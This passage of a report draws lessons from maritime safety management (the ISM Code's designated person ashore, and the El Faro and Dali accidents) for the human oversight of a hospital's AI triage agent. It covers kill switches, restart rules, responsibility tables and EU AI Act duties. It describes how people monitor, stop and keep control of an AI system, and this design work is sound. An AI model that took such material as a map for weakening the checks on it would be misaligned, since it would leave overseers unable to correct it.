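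Companies can also reduce the pressure themselves. Sampson, Acejo and colleagues (2016), in *The relationships between seafarers and shore-side personnel*, recommended that shore staff take fewer decisions away from crews and that offices stay open around the clock for ships in other time zones. They advised companies to consider whether performance targets for office staff might have harmful side effects. They also recommended permanent jobs for senior officers, mainly to help them resist improper demands from port officials. Job security might also help an officer who has to refuse a demand from the office.

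Automation again raises the question of who is answerable for a ship. IMO adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary standard, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. MarineLink reported in *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* that the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. A master ashore can act on that responsibility only while the communications link works and the remote controls respond.

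### Who answers for the triage agent

The hospital's triage agent also depends on several organisations, including the provider and the developer of the underlying model. Suppose the hospital hires an IT firm, the integrator, to connect the agent to patient records, the laboratory and the waiting list.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, use "integrator" more broadly, for anyone who builds a general-purpose model into a working system, including the agent's provider. They warn that integrators may bear responsibility for failures despite having little control over the underlying model. They also note that it is still unclear under the AI Act when an integrator's changes are large enough to create new legal duties.

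The table shows a proposed division of responsibility for the hospital. This division is inferred from shipping's experience, and most of it would have to be written into contracts.

| Party | Pays for | Can see | Can stop | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Running the model | The model's own records | Access to the model | Warning customers of faults and withdrawals |
| Agent's provider | Correcting the agent | The agent's logs | The agent at every hospital | Design, instructions and corrections |
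| Integrator | Correcting the connections | Data passing between the systems | The connections it runs | Sending the right data to the right place |
| Hospital's chief executive | Licence, oversight staff and manual cover | All logs and incident reports for the hospital | All use in the hospital | Whether the agent is safe enough to use there |
| Nurse in charge of the shift | Nothing | Patients, rankings and warnings | The agent in the emergency department | Acting on signs of danger |

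Whoever is answerable for something should be able to see it, pay for it and stop it. The nurse has no budget, so the hospital has to fund whatever the nurse needs to act, including enough colleagues to sort patients by hand.

Access to records matters most when a fault lies between two organisations. If the integrator changes a connection and patients' oxygen readings stop reaching the agent, the nurse sees strange rankings, but to the provider the agent appears to be working normally with the data it receives. Only the integrator's records show the missing readings, and a hospital without access to them is like the ship's safety manager who cannot open the technical files. The contract should give the hospital access to the records of every firm involved. Without such a clause, the hospital may also struggle to keep the logs that Article 26 of the AI Act will require, if they are stored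 on the provider's computers.

The split between budget and responsibility can also occur on land. Suppose a regional health authority chooses and pays for the agent used in six hospitals. One hospital's chief executive wants a doctor to review a sample of the agent's decisions each month, but the authority won't pay for the doctor's time. The authority resembles the shipowner who controls the repair budget. Under the panel's proposal, the authority would have to fund safe operation and name someone the hospital can contact about problems. If it refused, the chief executive should be able to decline to use the agent.

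### What EU law requires

The hospital will have a duty under Article 26 to suspend a risky agent, which it can do only if staff are able to stop the agent. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes such oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

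These provisions require a means of stopping the agent and a decision to use it when necessary. But the duty to suspend falls on the hospital as an organisation, and Article 26 does not specify who within it must decide. A nurse may have good reason to suspect a fault at three in the morning, when every manager is asleep. The hospital's rules should state that the nurse may stop the agent in the department on that suspicion, without first proving the fault.

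### Giving staff a switch they can use

A formal right to stop the agent is not enough. Gaube and colleagues argue that people can intervene only if they understand when they need to act and have the control to do so. Otherwise the organisation gives them responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of human control. The framework came out of a research seminar, and Gaube and colleagues do not claim to have tested it in a hospital.

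Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved was conventional flight control, not modern AI. The causes that Davis and colleagues list include a software change that the manufacturer deployed without adequate review and a lack of pilot training in countering the resulting errors. The pilots had the authority to take over from the automation but were not prepared to do it in time.

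The same paper describes a case in which the provider stopped the system. Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the only way to appeal was an online form. A provider may sometimes have good reason to cut off a customer quickly, but a hospital would suddenly have to triage patients without its agent. The hospital should negotiate a notice period for ordinary withdrawals and keep a manual triage method ready for sudden ones. The nurse will also need that method after switching the agent off.

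The hospital should have several ways to stop the agent, because some faults are much wider than others. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can correct or halt a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and can lead to retraining or redesign. In the emergency department, any nurse could overrule the agent's ranking of one patient. The nurse in charge could switch the agent off for the whole department. Either the chief executive or the AI oversight lead, who is the hospital's counterpart to the designated person ashore, could suspend it throughout the hospital.

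Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it, because a nurse who switches it off at three in the morning has to act on incomplete information, whereas the person who turns it back on can wait for an explanation. The oversight lead could approve the restart after the provider or integrator has found the fault, or after tests have shown that there probably wasn't one. Stopping the agent must also leave the department in a safe state. If it has ordered half of a patient's blood tests, staff need to see which ones it has not ordered.

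A calculation with invented numbers shows how readily staff should use the switch. Suppose that leaving a faulty agent on all night would cause an average of two extra serious delays in treatment. Switching to manual triage would cause an average of 0.1, whether or not the agent was faulty, because manual triage is slower. If *p* is the probability of a fault, leaving the agent on would cause an average of 2*p* extra delays, so switching it off is better whenever *p* is greater than 0.05.

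A nurse who thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault should stop the agent, even though most of these stops will be false alarms. If managers treat each false alarm as a mistake, nurses will learn to wait for more evidence, much as some ships' officers wait for the office. The right threshold for stopping the agent depends on how well the department copes without it. If the hospital has cut its triage staff since buying the agent, manual triage will cause longer delays, and the nurse in charge will feel the same kind of pressure as a master with a Friday deadline.

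The hospital should record every stop, who ordered it and how managers responded. A year without stops could mean that the agent worked well or that staff were afraid to stop it, so the hospital also needs to test whether they will use their authority. In a drill with invented patients, a manager could call the nurse in charge and ask to keep the agent running until morning.

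## Appointing a designated person

A nurse who switches off a faulty triage agent at night has dealt with the immediate danger. Somebody then has to find out what went wrong, get it fixed, and tell the chief executive if a department refuses to pay for the repair. In shipping, the designated person ashore does this kind of work.

### What the Code asks for

Section 4 of the ISM Code says that every company must name at least one person on land and give them "direct access to the highest level of management". The purpose of the role is to ensure the safe operation of each ship and "provide a link between the Company and those on board". The designated person's tasks are to monitor the safety and pollution-prevention aspects of each ship's operation and to ensure that the ship gets adequate resources and support from the shore.

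*The ISM designated person ashore* (2018), by the French captains' association AFCAN, goes through this text phrase by phrase. It takes "those on board" to mean the whole crew, because otherwise the Code would have named the master. The link bypasses the ordinary channels between ship and office when those channels fail. For example, a captain may ignore a deckhand's warning, or a manager ashore may fail to act on a captain's request.

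The British created the role of designated person after the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* failed to act on its captains' safety requests. The captains had asked for lamps on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were closed, and for a more powerful ballast pump. According to AFCAN, they did not even get a refusal. A qualified person ashore who saw these requests could at least have made sure that the captains got an answer.

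The Code requires the designated person to have "direct access" to the highest level of management, but it doesn't define that level or specify when and how much the designated person must report. AFCAN argues that the designated person must have access to whoever decides about money.

Designated persons have difficulty monitoring ships from an office. They visit ships, read drill and maintenance records, and carry out audits, but they learn about most operations only afterwards. AFCAN therefore calls the captain the designated person's natural representative on board, since the Code already requires the captain to check that the crew meets its requirements. This arrangement fails when the captain is the problem, and AFCAN's own examples include the *Costa Concordia*, where the crew needed a way to bypass the captain.

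The designated person's most demanding duty is to ensure resources, because they usually don't control the main budget. AFCAN suggests copying them into every safety-related request from a ship and every office decision on those requests. They can then see refusals even if nobody on board dares to complain.

### Who is qualified and who gets the job

The Code sets no qualifications for the role. IMO approved separate guidance on them in October 2007, and Sollien, Jensen and Schøyen (2014), in *Designated Person Ashore*, reproduce it. There are three ways to meet the educational standard:

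- a college or university qualification in management, engineering or physical science
- a ship officer's certificate and experience at sea
- other formal education and at least three years in a senior job in ship management

Under the guidance, the designated person should also be trained in the Code, auditing techniques and shipboard operations, and should have taken part in at least one audit of a marine management system. The person should have experience of presenting safety matters to top management and winning lasting support for improvements. The company should keep documents that prove the person's training and experience.

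Someone with a physics degree who has never worked at sea could meet this standard after training. Sollien and colleagues consider a strong maritime background essential, because an auditor who doesn't understand how a ship runs cannot audit one properly. All four designated persons they interviewed were former captains. But they found signs that surveyors from a classification society quite often meet designated persons who barely have the recommended qualifications.

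The broadest evidence on who holds the role comes from an old worldwide survey, which Anderson reported in *Managing Safety at Sea*. It dates from 2001, three years after the Code took effect. Ship operators described their designated persons as follows.

| Main job of the designated person | Share |
|---|---|
| Safety manager | 36% |
| Operations manager, technical manager or superintendent | 33% |
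| Managing director, chief executive or shipowner | 14% |
| Other managers and staff | 17% |

A third of the designated persons were therefore line managers, who probably ran the operations they were supposed to monitor. Another 14% were themselves at the highest level of management, to which designated persons are meant to have direct access. AFCAN rejects both arrangements. A fleet manager who decides on a ship's request for a new pump cannot also check whether the company treated the request properly.

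One captain who answered the survey described a designated person who had written the ship's manuals and "could see no wrong with his work". The designated person therefore ignored the crew's reports of faults in the manuals, and the crew stopped reporting.

Anderson sent out more than 70,000 questionnaires and received nearly 3,000 replies, or about 4%. People with strong feelings about the Code were probably more likely to reply, and many of the operators who replied were designated persons themselves. The shares may also have changed in 25 years. But small companies still have a reason to combine jobs. As Anderson points out, a company with two ships and three people in its office can hardly afford a full-time designated person. According to AFCAN, some small companies plan to share a designated person with each other, and it sees nothing in the Code to prevent this.

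### What designated persons and crews say

The four designated persons whom Sollien and colleagues interviewed were content. Two worked for a tanker company, one for a dry-cargo company and one for a ferry line. All had direct access to top management and said management took their reports seriously. They could order safety equipment if they could justify the cost. They were willing to go above the technical department, but regarded this as drastic and would try to settle the matter with the department first.

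Seafarers who mentioned the role in the survey for IMO's 2024 study were much less satisfied. One called it "a relatively toothless position with limited authority to change things". Others complained that the designated person was too closely integrated into senior management to be impartial. Two said that designated persons didn't communicate with their ships, and two said that they lacked competence. One of them pointed out that everyone on board needs a certificate to get a job, whereas the designated person "can be anybody".

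Neither source shows how common these experiences are. Four people describing their own jobs are unlikely to call themselves ineffective. Only seven seafarers raised the role, its competence requirements or its lack of independence and authority, and the survey invited criticism by asking what needed improvement. The panel's interviews help somewhat, because they covered governments and companies as well as crews. The interviewees generally thought that the Code made the role clear enough but that companies did not implement it properly. Some worried about workload, training and authority.

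Audits detect almost none of this. In the records that the panel obtained, non-conformities concerning the designated person made up only 0.9% of those found in company audits and at most 0.2% of those found in ship audits. The low ship figure is partly expected because the designated person works ashore, but the company figure is more revealing. As with the master's authority, auditors can check what the company has written down, here a name and a line on the organisation chart, but not whether the chief executive listens to the designated person.

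Auditors might not even check the person's competence. DNV GL, the classification society in the Norwegian study, didn't consider it part of its task to judge a designated person's qualifications. *The Evolving Role of the Designated Person Ashore*, a white paper from the consultancy GMCG, calls for flag States and classification societies to audit the role more closely. GMCG sells courses for designated persons and would benefit from stricter audits, but the panel's figures support its argument. A hospital shouldn't treat an audit with no findings as evidence that its AI oversight lead has any influence.

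### Whether the designated person takes the blame

Naming one person for safety gives prosecutors and injured people someone to pursue. Anderson wrote in *Keystone or scapegoat?* that "many grey areas" remained in the role and its responsibilities more than seven years after the Code took effect. None of the four designated persons in the Norwegian study had special insurance, though all of them thought that they could face a civil claim after an accident and that their company might make them a scapegoat if they had been negligent.

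Sollien and colleagues found little sign that this happens. They looked at nine British accident investigations from 2006 to 2012. All nine examined the company's safety management system, but none specifically mentioned the designated person. After the *Full City* ran aground in Norway and spilled about 300 tonnes of oil, a court sentenced the master to six months in prison and the third officer to two. The accident report did not mention the designated person's role.

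American prosecutors charged a designated person in the case of the *Freja Jutlandic*, which Anderson describes. They alleged that he told the master to hide temporary and possibly dangerous hull repairs from the Coast Guard, and that the two conspired to falsify log books. He faced up to five years in prison on each charge. The prosecution seems to have stalled, partly because the ship's owners and operators declared bankruptcy. The case shows that a designated person can face criminal charges, but any employee could be prosecuted for the kind of cover-up alleged here. It doesn't show that a designated person who monitors honestly and misses a fault runs the same risk.

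Insurers disagree about the danger to designated persons. Two firms that sell special policies told customers that designated persons need them, while two large Scandinavian insurers, Gard and Skuld, saw too little demand to offer any. ITIC's *Designated Person*, published in 2000, is more persuasive because ITIC doubted that such cover was necessary even though it sold it. The paper argues that the role makes senior managers' position harder. Before the Code, they could say that they had left everything to a superintendent and knew nothing of what happened on board. They can no longer say this once a designated person has told them about a danger.

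The designated person's duties also need careful wording. The Code makes this person responsible for monitoring ships' operations. Britain's 1998 regulations added responsibility for taking the steps necessary to ensure compliance, and for seeing that each ship was properly crewed, equipped and maintained. They also required companies to provide enough authority and resources. Without these, a person with a duty to ensure good maintenance could be held responsible for repairs that the company had refused to fund. A hospital should avoid this by stating that its AI oversight lead is responsible for checking and reporting, while the chief executive is responsible for what the hospital does about the reports.

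### The *El Faro*

On 29 September 2015 the American cargo ship *El Faro* left Florida for Puerto Rico as a storm strengthened near the Bahamas. The master, Michael Davidson, took a more southerly course than usual, which led the ship almost directly towards the storm, by then Hurricane Joaquin. All 33 people on board died. The U.S. Coast Guard's board of investigation heard 76 witnesses. According to the Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), the crew identified flooding in a large cargo hold shortly after 5:30 on the morning of 1 October. The ship then lost propulsion and drifted. At about seven o'clock Davidson contacted the company.

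Davidson first rang the mobile phone of the designated person, John Lawrence, and left a voicemail (The Maritime Executive, *Staff Didn't Perceive Danger in El Faro's Distress Call*). He then tried the company's emergency call centre. The operator asked him to spell the ship's name (Maritime Professional, *El Faro Captain's Pleas for Help Played at Hearing*). The call centre put him on hold four times (WOKV, *El Faro's shoreside contact underestimated gravity of ship's situation*). "The clock is ticking," Davidson told the operator. Lawrence testified that he called back quickly, found the captain calm and then alerted the Coast Guard.

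A faster answer would probably not have saved the ship, which by then was flooding and without power near the centre of a hurricane. But the company's arrangement relied on one mobile phone, and the people providing backup could not immediately help a captain in distress.

The more serious failure came earlier. According to The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Releases Final Report on El Faro Tragedy*, the Coast Guard board concluded that the operator, TOTE, had not identified heavy weather as a risk in its safety management system and had not adequately supported the crew during the voyage. TOTE had once helped its masters plan for, track and avoid storms, but its former designated person said the company had deliberately stopped. In its final memo on the case, the U.S. Coast Guard called that decision "irresponsible and inexcusable" for a company whose ships regularly crossed a hurricane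 zone. It also rejected the idea that the master's overriding authority freed the company from its duty to support him.

The master's own decisions also contributed. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, criticised him for mustering the crew late, but it too listed the company's inadequate oversight and safety management system among the contributing factors. TOTE had a designated person, as the Code requires, but its ships still sailed without help in planning for storms. Ensuring such support is one of the designated person's two tasks under section 4.

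To save a doctor's time, a hospital could make the same mistake by cancelling the monthly review of the triage agent's decisions. Nothing would go wrong that week, but the AI oversight lead would need to notice the cancellation, ask who approved it, and take the matter to the chief executive before a bad update arrived.

### One person or a team, inside or outside

A company representative told IMO's panel that the job had become too big for an individual. The representative thought the designated person should remain the contact, but accountability should pass to risk management teams on board and ashore. A port State control official wanted each designated person to look after only a small number of ships. The panel left the matter open and recommended that IMO consider whether the designated person is "a role or a function".

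The Code already permits "a person or persons", so a company can divide the work, but dividing the accountability is riskier. If five people share the duty to warn the chief executive, each may assume that another has done so. Crews also need one name to remember. The *El Faro* shows the danger of relying on one person, who will sometimes miss a call. A sensible compromise is to make one person accountable for passing on warnings, give deputies the same authority when that person is away, and let specialists do much of the checking.

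Opinions also differ on how close the designated person should be to management. Seafarers complained that designated persons have no power and are too close to the people who do. Participants in the 2024 study suggested making the role independent of senior management and giving its holder protection similar to the master's. Sollien and colleagues, however, concluded that a designated person cannot succeed without full support from top management and good cooperation with the technical department. An outsider might be impartial but hear about problems late and have little influence over the budget.

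These positions conflict less if independence means independence from the people who run the ships. A designated person can stay out of operations and still talk to the chief executive every day. AFCAN prefers a manager from elsewhere in the company, such as the quality manager, but warns that this person may need training or outside technical advice.

The chief executive may still be the obstacle. Sollien and colleagues give the example of a fault serious enough to keep a ship in port. A designated person is unlikely to report it as a major non-conformity without consulting senior managers, who may want to downgrade it to avoid a delay. A managing director may also keep bad news from the board. The Code does not require access to the board, but a designated person who has access to its chair can raise such disputes there. Sollien and colleagues compared the organisation charts of two companies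 and could not say which worked better overall, but they thought access to the chair was an advantage, other things being equal.

### Similar roles for AI

Some organisations that use or build AI already have comparable posts. In England's National Health Service, the 2018 version of the standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. This is stricter than IMO's guidance, which does not require a designated person to have served at sea. The stricter rule suits the triage agent well, since someone who has worked with patients is more likely to notice that a ranking makes no medical sense.

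In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to keep or appoint chief AI officers, who would both promote the use of AI and manage its risks. It also let these officers waive some of the required safeguards for high-impact uses. Giving one officer both tasks helps because the officer knows what the agency is deploying and has influence over it. But it creates the same conflict as making a fleet manager the designated person, because an officer whose success depends on how widely the agency uses AI has a reason to overlook problems.

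Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks from its models, this officer oversaw how the company implemented the policy and checked whether it allocated enough resources. The officer also received reports of possible non-compliance and had to notify the board of serious cases. The duty concerning resources resembles one in section 4 of the Code, and the duty to notify the board goes further than its counterpart there. But the officer also approved decisions to train and deploy models, so the same person made some of the main decisions under the policy and monitored compliance with it.

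### A specification for the AI oversight lead

The hospital could write the following terms into its AI oversight lead's job description. They are inferred from shipping's experience, and nobody appears to have tested them as a set.

| Element | Terms for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Monitor all AI in use and suspend it if necessary; take no part in buying, promoting or running it |
| Access | Meet the chief executive every month, contact them at any time, and go to the board's chair if they do not act |
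| Information | Receive copies of all safety-related requests about AI and the decisions on them |
| Budget | Spend up to a fixed sum on tests, repairs and outside advice without a department's approval |
| Competence | Have clinical experience, training in auditing and a working knowledge of how AI systems fail |
| Protection | Only the board can dismiss or transfer the lead; the hospital pays legal costs for work done in good faith |
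| Span | A limit on deployments per person, and a deputy with equal authority |

Suppose the emergency department asks for €6,000 to test a new version of the triage agent on invented stroke cases, and its manager refuses. The lead sees the refusal because they are copied on both messages. If the lead's own budget can cover the test, it goes ahead. If not, the lead takes the request to the chief executive, who must approve it or give written reasons for refusing. This prevents the request from going unanswered, as the captains' requests did before the *Herald* disaster.

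The lead can't be completely independent of operations if the hospital also asks them to approve restarts. Another person should then review those decisions, because the lead would otherwise be checking their own work.

One person may not have all the necessary knowledge. An emergency doctor may not understand software updates, and an engineer may not understand patients. The hospital could appoint either one and pay for the other's time. Whoever is appointed must be able to explain to a chief executive how a technical fault could harm patients. Under IMO's guidance, a designated person's competence includes winning management's support, which is easy to forget when hiring for technical skill.

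The workload needs a calculation before the appointment. Suppose the hospital uses 30 AI systems and the lead spends two days on each of them every quarter. The reviews alone would take

30 systems × 2 days × 4 quarters = 240 days a year.

A year has about 260 weekdays, or 225 after 35 days of leave and public holidays, so one full-time person could not finish the reviews even with no incidents. If the lead reserves half of those 225 days for incidents, training and meetings, the remaining 112 or so are enough for 14 systems at eight days per system per year.

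The hospital could appoint more people or review its less dangerous systems less often. If six of the 30 can seriously harm patients, reviewing each of those for two days a quarter takes 48 days a year. Reviewing each of the other 24 for half a day twice a year adds 24 days, for a total of 72, which one person can manage. But this depends on sorting the systems correctly, and a harmless scheduling tool can become dangerous if staff start using it to decide which patients to see first. The lead should check the sorting whenever the use of a system changes.

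Reviews are only part of the lead's responsibilities. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so even a lead with only five systems needs deputies if nurses are to be able to reach someone every night.

### Checking that the role is real

Simple tests can show whether the oversight lead has any power, which an organisation chart can't. For example, the hospital can ring the emergency number without warning at three in the morning and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can suspend the agent. The hospital fails the test if the person who answers has never heard of the agent. The caller should choose a night when the lead is on leave, and should test the backup route too.

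A board member can ask night-shift nurses who they would contact if their manager ignored a warning about the agent. In Anderson's survey, only 6% of seafarers did not know who their designated person was. But knowing the name is a low standard, so the board member should also ask whether anyone has contacted that person and what happened afterwards.

Spending records are harder to embellish. The board can take the last ten requests for safety spending that a department refused and check what the lead did about each. If the lead never saw them, the hospital is not passing on the information. If the lead took several to the chief executive, who refused them all, the lead's access to the chief executive may be a formality. The chief executive may have had good reasons, though, and the written replies should show them.

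The board should also find out whether the lead's objections have ever delayed a launch, restored a cancelled check or changed a contract. With a new lead, this may not have happened yet. If it still hasn't happened after two years and dozens of updates, the board should speak to the lead without the chief executive present.

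## Writing procedures that match the work

An AI oversight lead who wants to know how staff use a triage agent will probably start with the written procedure and the completed forms. On ships, these documents often don't match how anyone does the work. IMO's 2024 study calls the manual's version "work as imagined".

The ISM Code lets each company decide what its procedures contain, so a company could write short instructions that suit each ship. But many manuals have become long and generic, and many crews treat the paperwork as a separate job from the work it describes.

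### What researchers saw on board

Bhattacharya (2012), in *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, studied two tanker companies between 2006 and 2009. The study drew on interviews with 20 office staff and 67 seafarers, and on 49 days of observation during four voyages. Both companies had good reputations, and port inspectors detained their ships much less often than the industry average.

Managers in both offices thought their safety management system was robust, and they blamed accidents on seafarers who didn't follow it. The seafarers all said their own skill and experience kept them safe. One engineer thought the manual might help someone who lacked the basics or faced a rare task, but was otherwise "best left on those shelves". A chief officer complained that the tank-cleaning procedure listed checks everyone knew but didn't explain how to fix problems, which came up every day.

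Officers spent several hours a week on forms and checklists, often in the evening or during their watch. They completed some of these long after the job and falsified others. Bhattacharya saw a second officer who was supposed to be keeping watch fill in planning forms for a passage the ship had already finished.

The engineers on one ship used their own manual instead of the official one. It listed the hazards earlier crews had met in each maintenance job, with step-by-step instructions and diagrams of the ship's pipes. Crews had used it since before the current managers took over. The engineers kept it up to date themselves, so they clearly didn't object to written instructions as such.

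Bhattacharya concludes that the Code failed in both companies. That is a strong claim, since both had low detention rates and the study didn't measure whether the paperwork led to accidents. Seafarers may also overrate their own skill. But the observations show that the forms in the office were poor evidence of what happened on board.

Other researchers found similar problems by different methods. Vandeskog did fieldwork on eight ships over two and a half years. According to IMO's review of the literature, most seafarers on them had a negative view of their ship's system, and many saw it as an imposition, because they could not connect its rules with their own health and safety. Anderson's worldwide survey, published in 2003, found too much paperwork, irrelevant checklists and too little involvement of crews. Bhattacharya notes that seafarers in that survey were more critical of the Code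 than managers, and that those from countries such as Britain were more dismissive than those from India or the Philippines. Anderson suspected cultural differences. Another possible reason is that some seafarers have more to lose by criticising their employer.

The Finnish study by Lappalainen and colleagues is more favourable. Most participants stressed the Code's benefits, especially better cooperation between ship and shore and greater safety awareness. They also described complicated manuals that did not match what crews did. A company can evidently gain from a safety management system even if parts of its manual are useless.

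The manuals may be a heavier burden now. IMO's study cites a 2024 master's thesis by Xian, who measured the size of ships' safety management systems and found that the number of forms and checklists crews must complete each day affected their workload and efficiency.

In the 2024 survey, 125 of the 273 seafarers who answered the open question, or 45.8%, raised problems with how companies put the Code into practice. Excess paperwork alone accounted for 27.5%. Because the question invited criticism, these shares are weak evidence about seafarers in general. But every group that IMO's panel interviewed, including the companies and governments that run the system, also said it had increased paperwork.

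### How the gap forms

Suppose a sailor on the Singapore firm's bulk carrier falls from a ladder while cleaning a hold. The office has to show that it has responded, so it adds a ladder checklist. One company representative told IMO's panel that managers ashore face the same question after each incident or near miss: "What have you added to the checklist?" The manual grows with every incident and hardly ever shrinks, because nobody has a comparable reason to remove an old checklist, and whoever did so might have to explain the decision after the next accident.

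Someone in the office writes the new checklist for the whole fleet. The managers in Bhattacharya's study had sensible reasons for standard procedures, since they could not see what happened on their ships and the crews changed completely every few months. But a checklist written for 40 ships contains questions about ladders that the bulk carrier does not have, and may leave out the ladder on board that is dangerous.

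The office also keeps the completed forms in case of a lawsuit or an investigation. One seafarer in the 2024 survey thought that forms should help crews operate ships safely instead of being "a mechanism for blame, personal liability or corporate protection", and asked how a 29-page familiarisation form could support anyone. A sailor about to climb a ladder needs to know only the few hazards that could be fatal, but a form meant to protect the company has to cover every hazard the company might later have to answer for.

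If the crew doesn't have time for the checklist, someone ticks the boxes after the job. The office receives a complete set of forms and concludes that the procedure works. A manager quoted by Bhattacharya said, "Until the paperwork is done the job is not done." Auditors, who often rely on documents, may reach the same conclusion as the office. When another sailor falls, the crew appears to have ignored a good procedure, so the office adds another check or more training.

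### Small crews and false records

Each flag State approves a minimum crew for each ship. All the groups that IMO's panel interviewed said these minimums were often too low. Some governments calculate them from a table of tonnage and engine power. According to one company representative, the minimum is enough "to take the vessel from A to B, nothing else". It may not allow for maintenance, cargo work, inspections in port or the paperwork.

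The Code requires enough people for all aspects of safe operation, and several companies said they always carried more than the minimum crew. One said 99% of its fleet did. But interviewees described "flag shopping", in which owners register their ships wherever the government accepts the smallest crew. A careful company that hires two more sailors then has higher costs than its competitors.

Tired crews have little time for long forms. IMO's study cites a survey in which Andrei and colleagues questioned 1,026 seafarers on ships flying 23 different flags. About 30% worked more than 69 hours a week, and about 40% worked under time pressure.

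Records of working hours are the clearest case of paperwork that doesn't match practice. International rules set minimum hours of rest, and ships must keep records of them. A 2024 study by Bhatia and colleagues, cited by IMO's panel, compared a port inspection campaign with a survey of 4,860 seafarers. Compliance was 90% or more in the inspections but between 11.7% and 16.1% in the survey. Exhausted seafarers may have been more likely to reply, but that could hardly explain a difference of more than 70 percentage points.

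One seafarer in the 2024 survey said the crew used every trick to keep their recorded hours out of the "red", because otherwise the company told them they had organised the work badly. Recording the true hours didn't bring any extra people. In a hospital, a form requiring nurses to confirm a full review of every AI decision would similarly tempt them to confirm reviews they had no time to do.

### The pump on the *Dali*

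On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* gives the probable cause as a blackout due to a loose signal wire. The ship lost propulsion and steering too close to the bridge for the crew to recover.

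NTSB's full report of the same title (2025) also describes how the crew had, for at least seven months, supplied two of the ship's generators with fuel from a flushing pump instead of the pumps designed for the job. The ship's operator, Synergy, had failed to notice. Unlike the proper pumps, the flushing pump did not restart automatically after a blackout, so someone had to go two decks below the engine control room to restart it.

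The crew restored power 58 seconds after the first blackout, but the flushing pump stayed off. The two generators ran short of fuel, and the ship lost power again about a minute later. It hit the bridge about two minutes after that. The NTSB concluded that the second blackout would probably not have happened with the proper pumps. It did not list the flushing pump in the probable cause, and the main engine had already stopped in the first blackout.

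The engineers made this choice because they believed that the proper pumps and pipes contained fuel that broke emission rules in some areas, and perhaps bacteria that could contaminate the whole system. Cleaning them would have taken several days. Newcomers learned to run the machinery partly from the previous crew's notes, and all ten people in the engineering department were on their first contract with the *Dali*.

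Synergy had many chances to notice. Its experts ashore were in touch with the crew at least once a day and could monitor equipment remotely. Its managers inspected the ship twice a year, for at least a week each time. A photograph in the August 2023 inspection report shows pressure on the flushing pump's gauges, which suggests the pump was running. But the pump was not on the list of things to check, and the inspector wrote nothing about it.

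Synergy's safety management system included a fuel management plan but didn't specify which pumps should feed the generators, so the crew did not break a written procedure by using the flushing pump. NTSB found that the crew of at least one other Synergy ship also used the flushing pump to feed generators. After the accident, a manager told the crews he supervised to stop. When NTSB published its report 20 months later, the company had still not put that instruction into its written procedures.

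Three days before the accident, the crew had completed a six-monthly inspection of the switchboard that contained the loose wire and reported nothing abnormal. The shipbuilder recommended checking the connections in such equipment but did not specify how. The NTSB does not suggest that the crew falsified the inspection. Even an honestly completed inspection gives little assurance if the procedure doesn't describe a check that would find the fault.

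### When a written procedure is necessary

The accident reports are a reason to be cautious about throwing out most of a company's manual in response to complaints about paperwork. In 11 of the 65 reports that IMO's panel analysed (17%), a written procedure was missing and its absence contributed to the accident. The panel's way of selecting reports probably raised that share.

In another 26 reports, individuals did not follow an existing procedure. They may have been careless, or the procedure may not have suited the work, but the panel's count does not distinguish between these explanations. In a further category, the whole organisation had stopped following its own rules. The panel's example is a manual that requires a lookout on the bridge at all times when everyone, including the company's managers, accepts that there is none.

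The *Dali*'s flushing pump needed a written rule because it showed no sign of danger until the power failed, and even a good engineer new to the ship might have left it running. Similarly, if the triage agent ranks patients as usual when, for example, their oxygen readings are missing, the procedure has to include this because a nurse cannot be expected to guess it.

Some obvious tasks also need a check. Everyone on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* knew that the bow doors had to be shut before the ship sailed. The company still needed a reliable way to confirm that they were shut, because sailing with them open even once could sink the ship. By contrast, a checklist of a dozen minor details takes up an experienced officer's attention and prevents very little.

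### Writing with the people who do the work

People in almost every part of the industry gave IMO's panel similar advice. They said manuals should be simpler, specific to the ship, easy to search and free of unnecessary forms, and that seafarers should have more say in them. These are experienced users' opinions, not trial results, but they agree with the field studies.

Inviting comments is not enough, because workers may be afraid to give them. In Bhattacharya's study, ordinary sailors kept quiet at safety meetings because they worried about their next contract, but their managers blamed poor English or a lack of training or motivation. A hospital that emails a draft procedure to agency nurses and receives no objections may also be misreading their silence. It would do better to pay two or three nurses, including one who works nights, to help write the draft.

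The engineers' own manual on the tanker shows how useful local knowledge can be, and the flushing pump on the *Dali* shows its risks. Crews passed on both without the office's help. The office therefore needs to find out what methods crews have worked out for themselves and have someone with technical knowledge check them, so that it can adopt the good ones and stop the dangerous ones.

Instructions for a single ship also have a drawback, because seafarers who change ships have to learn a new set. A reasonable compromise is a short common procedure for the fleet, with a page for each ship that its crew keeps up to date and the office approves. The hospital could do the same for the triage agent. Every department would use the same rules for overruling and stopping it, and the emergency department's page would list the local connections and the faults that nurses have seen.

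The hospital can test a draft procedure before adopting it. A nurse who did not help write it could use it to handle an invented case in which a patient's oxygen reading has not reached the agent. An observer would watch without helping and note where the nurse hesitates, searches for a page or asks a colleague. Each of these points to a fault in the text or the software. Some tests should take place at night, because a test on a quiet afternoon may miss faults that matter then.

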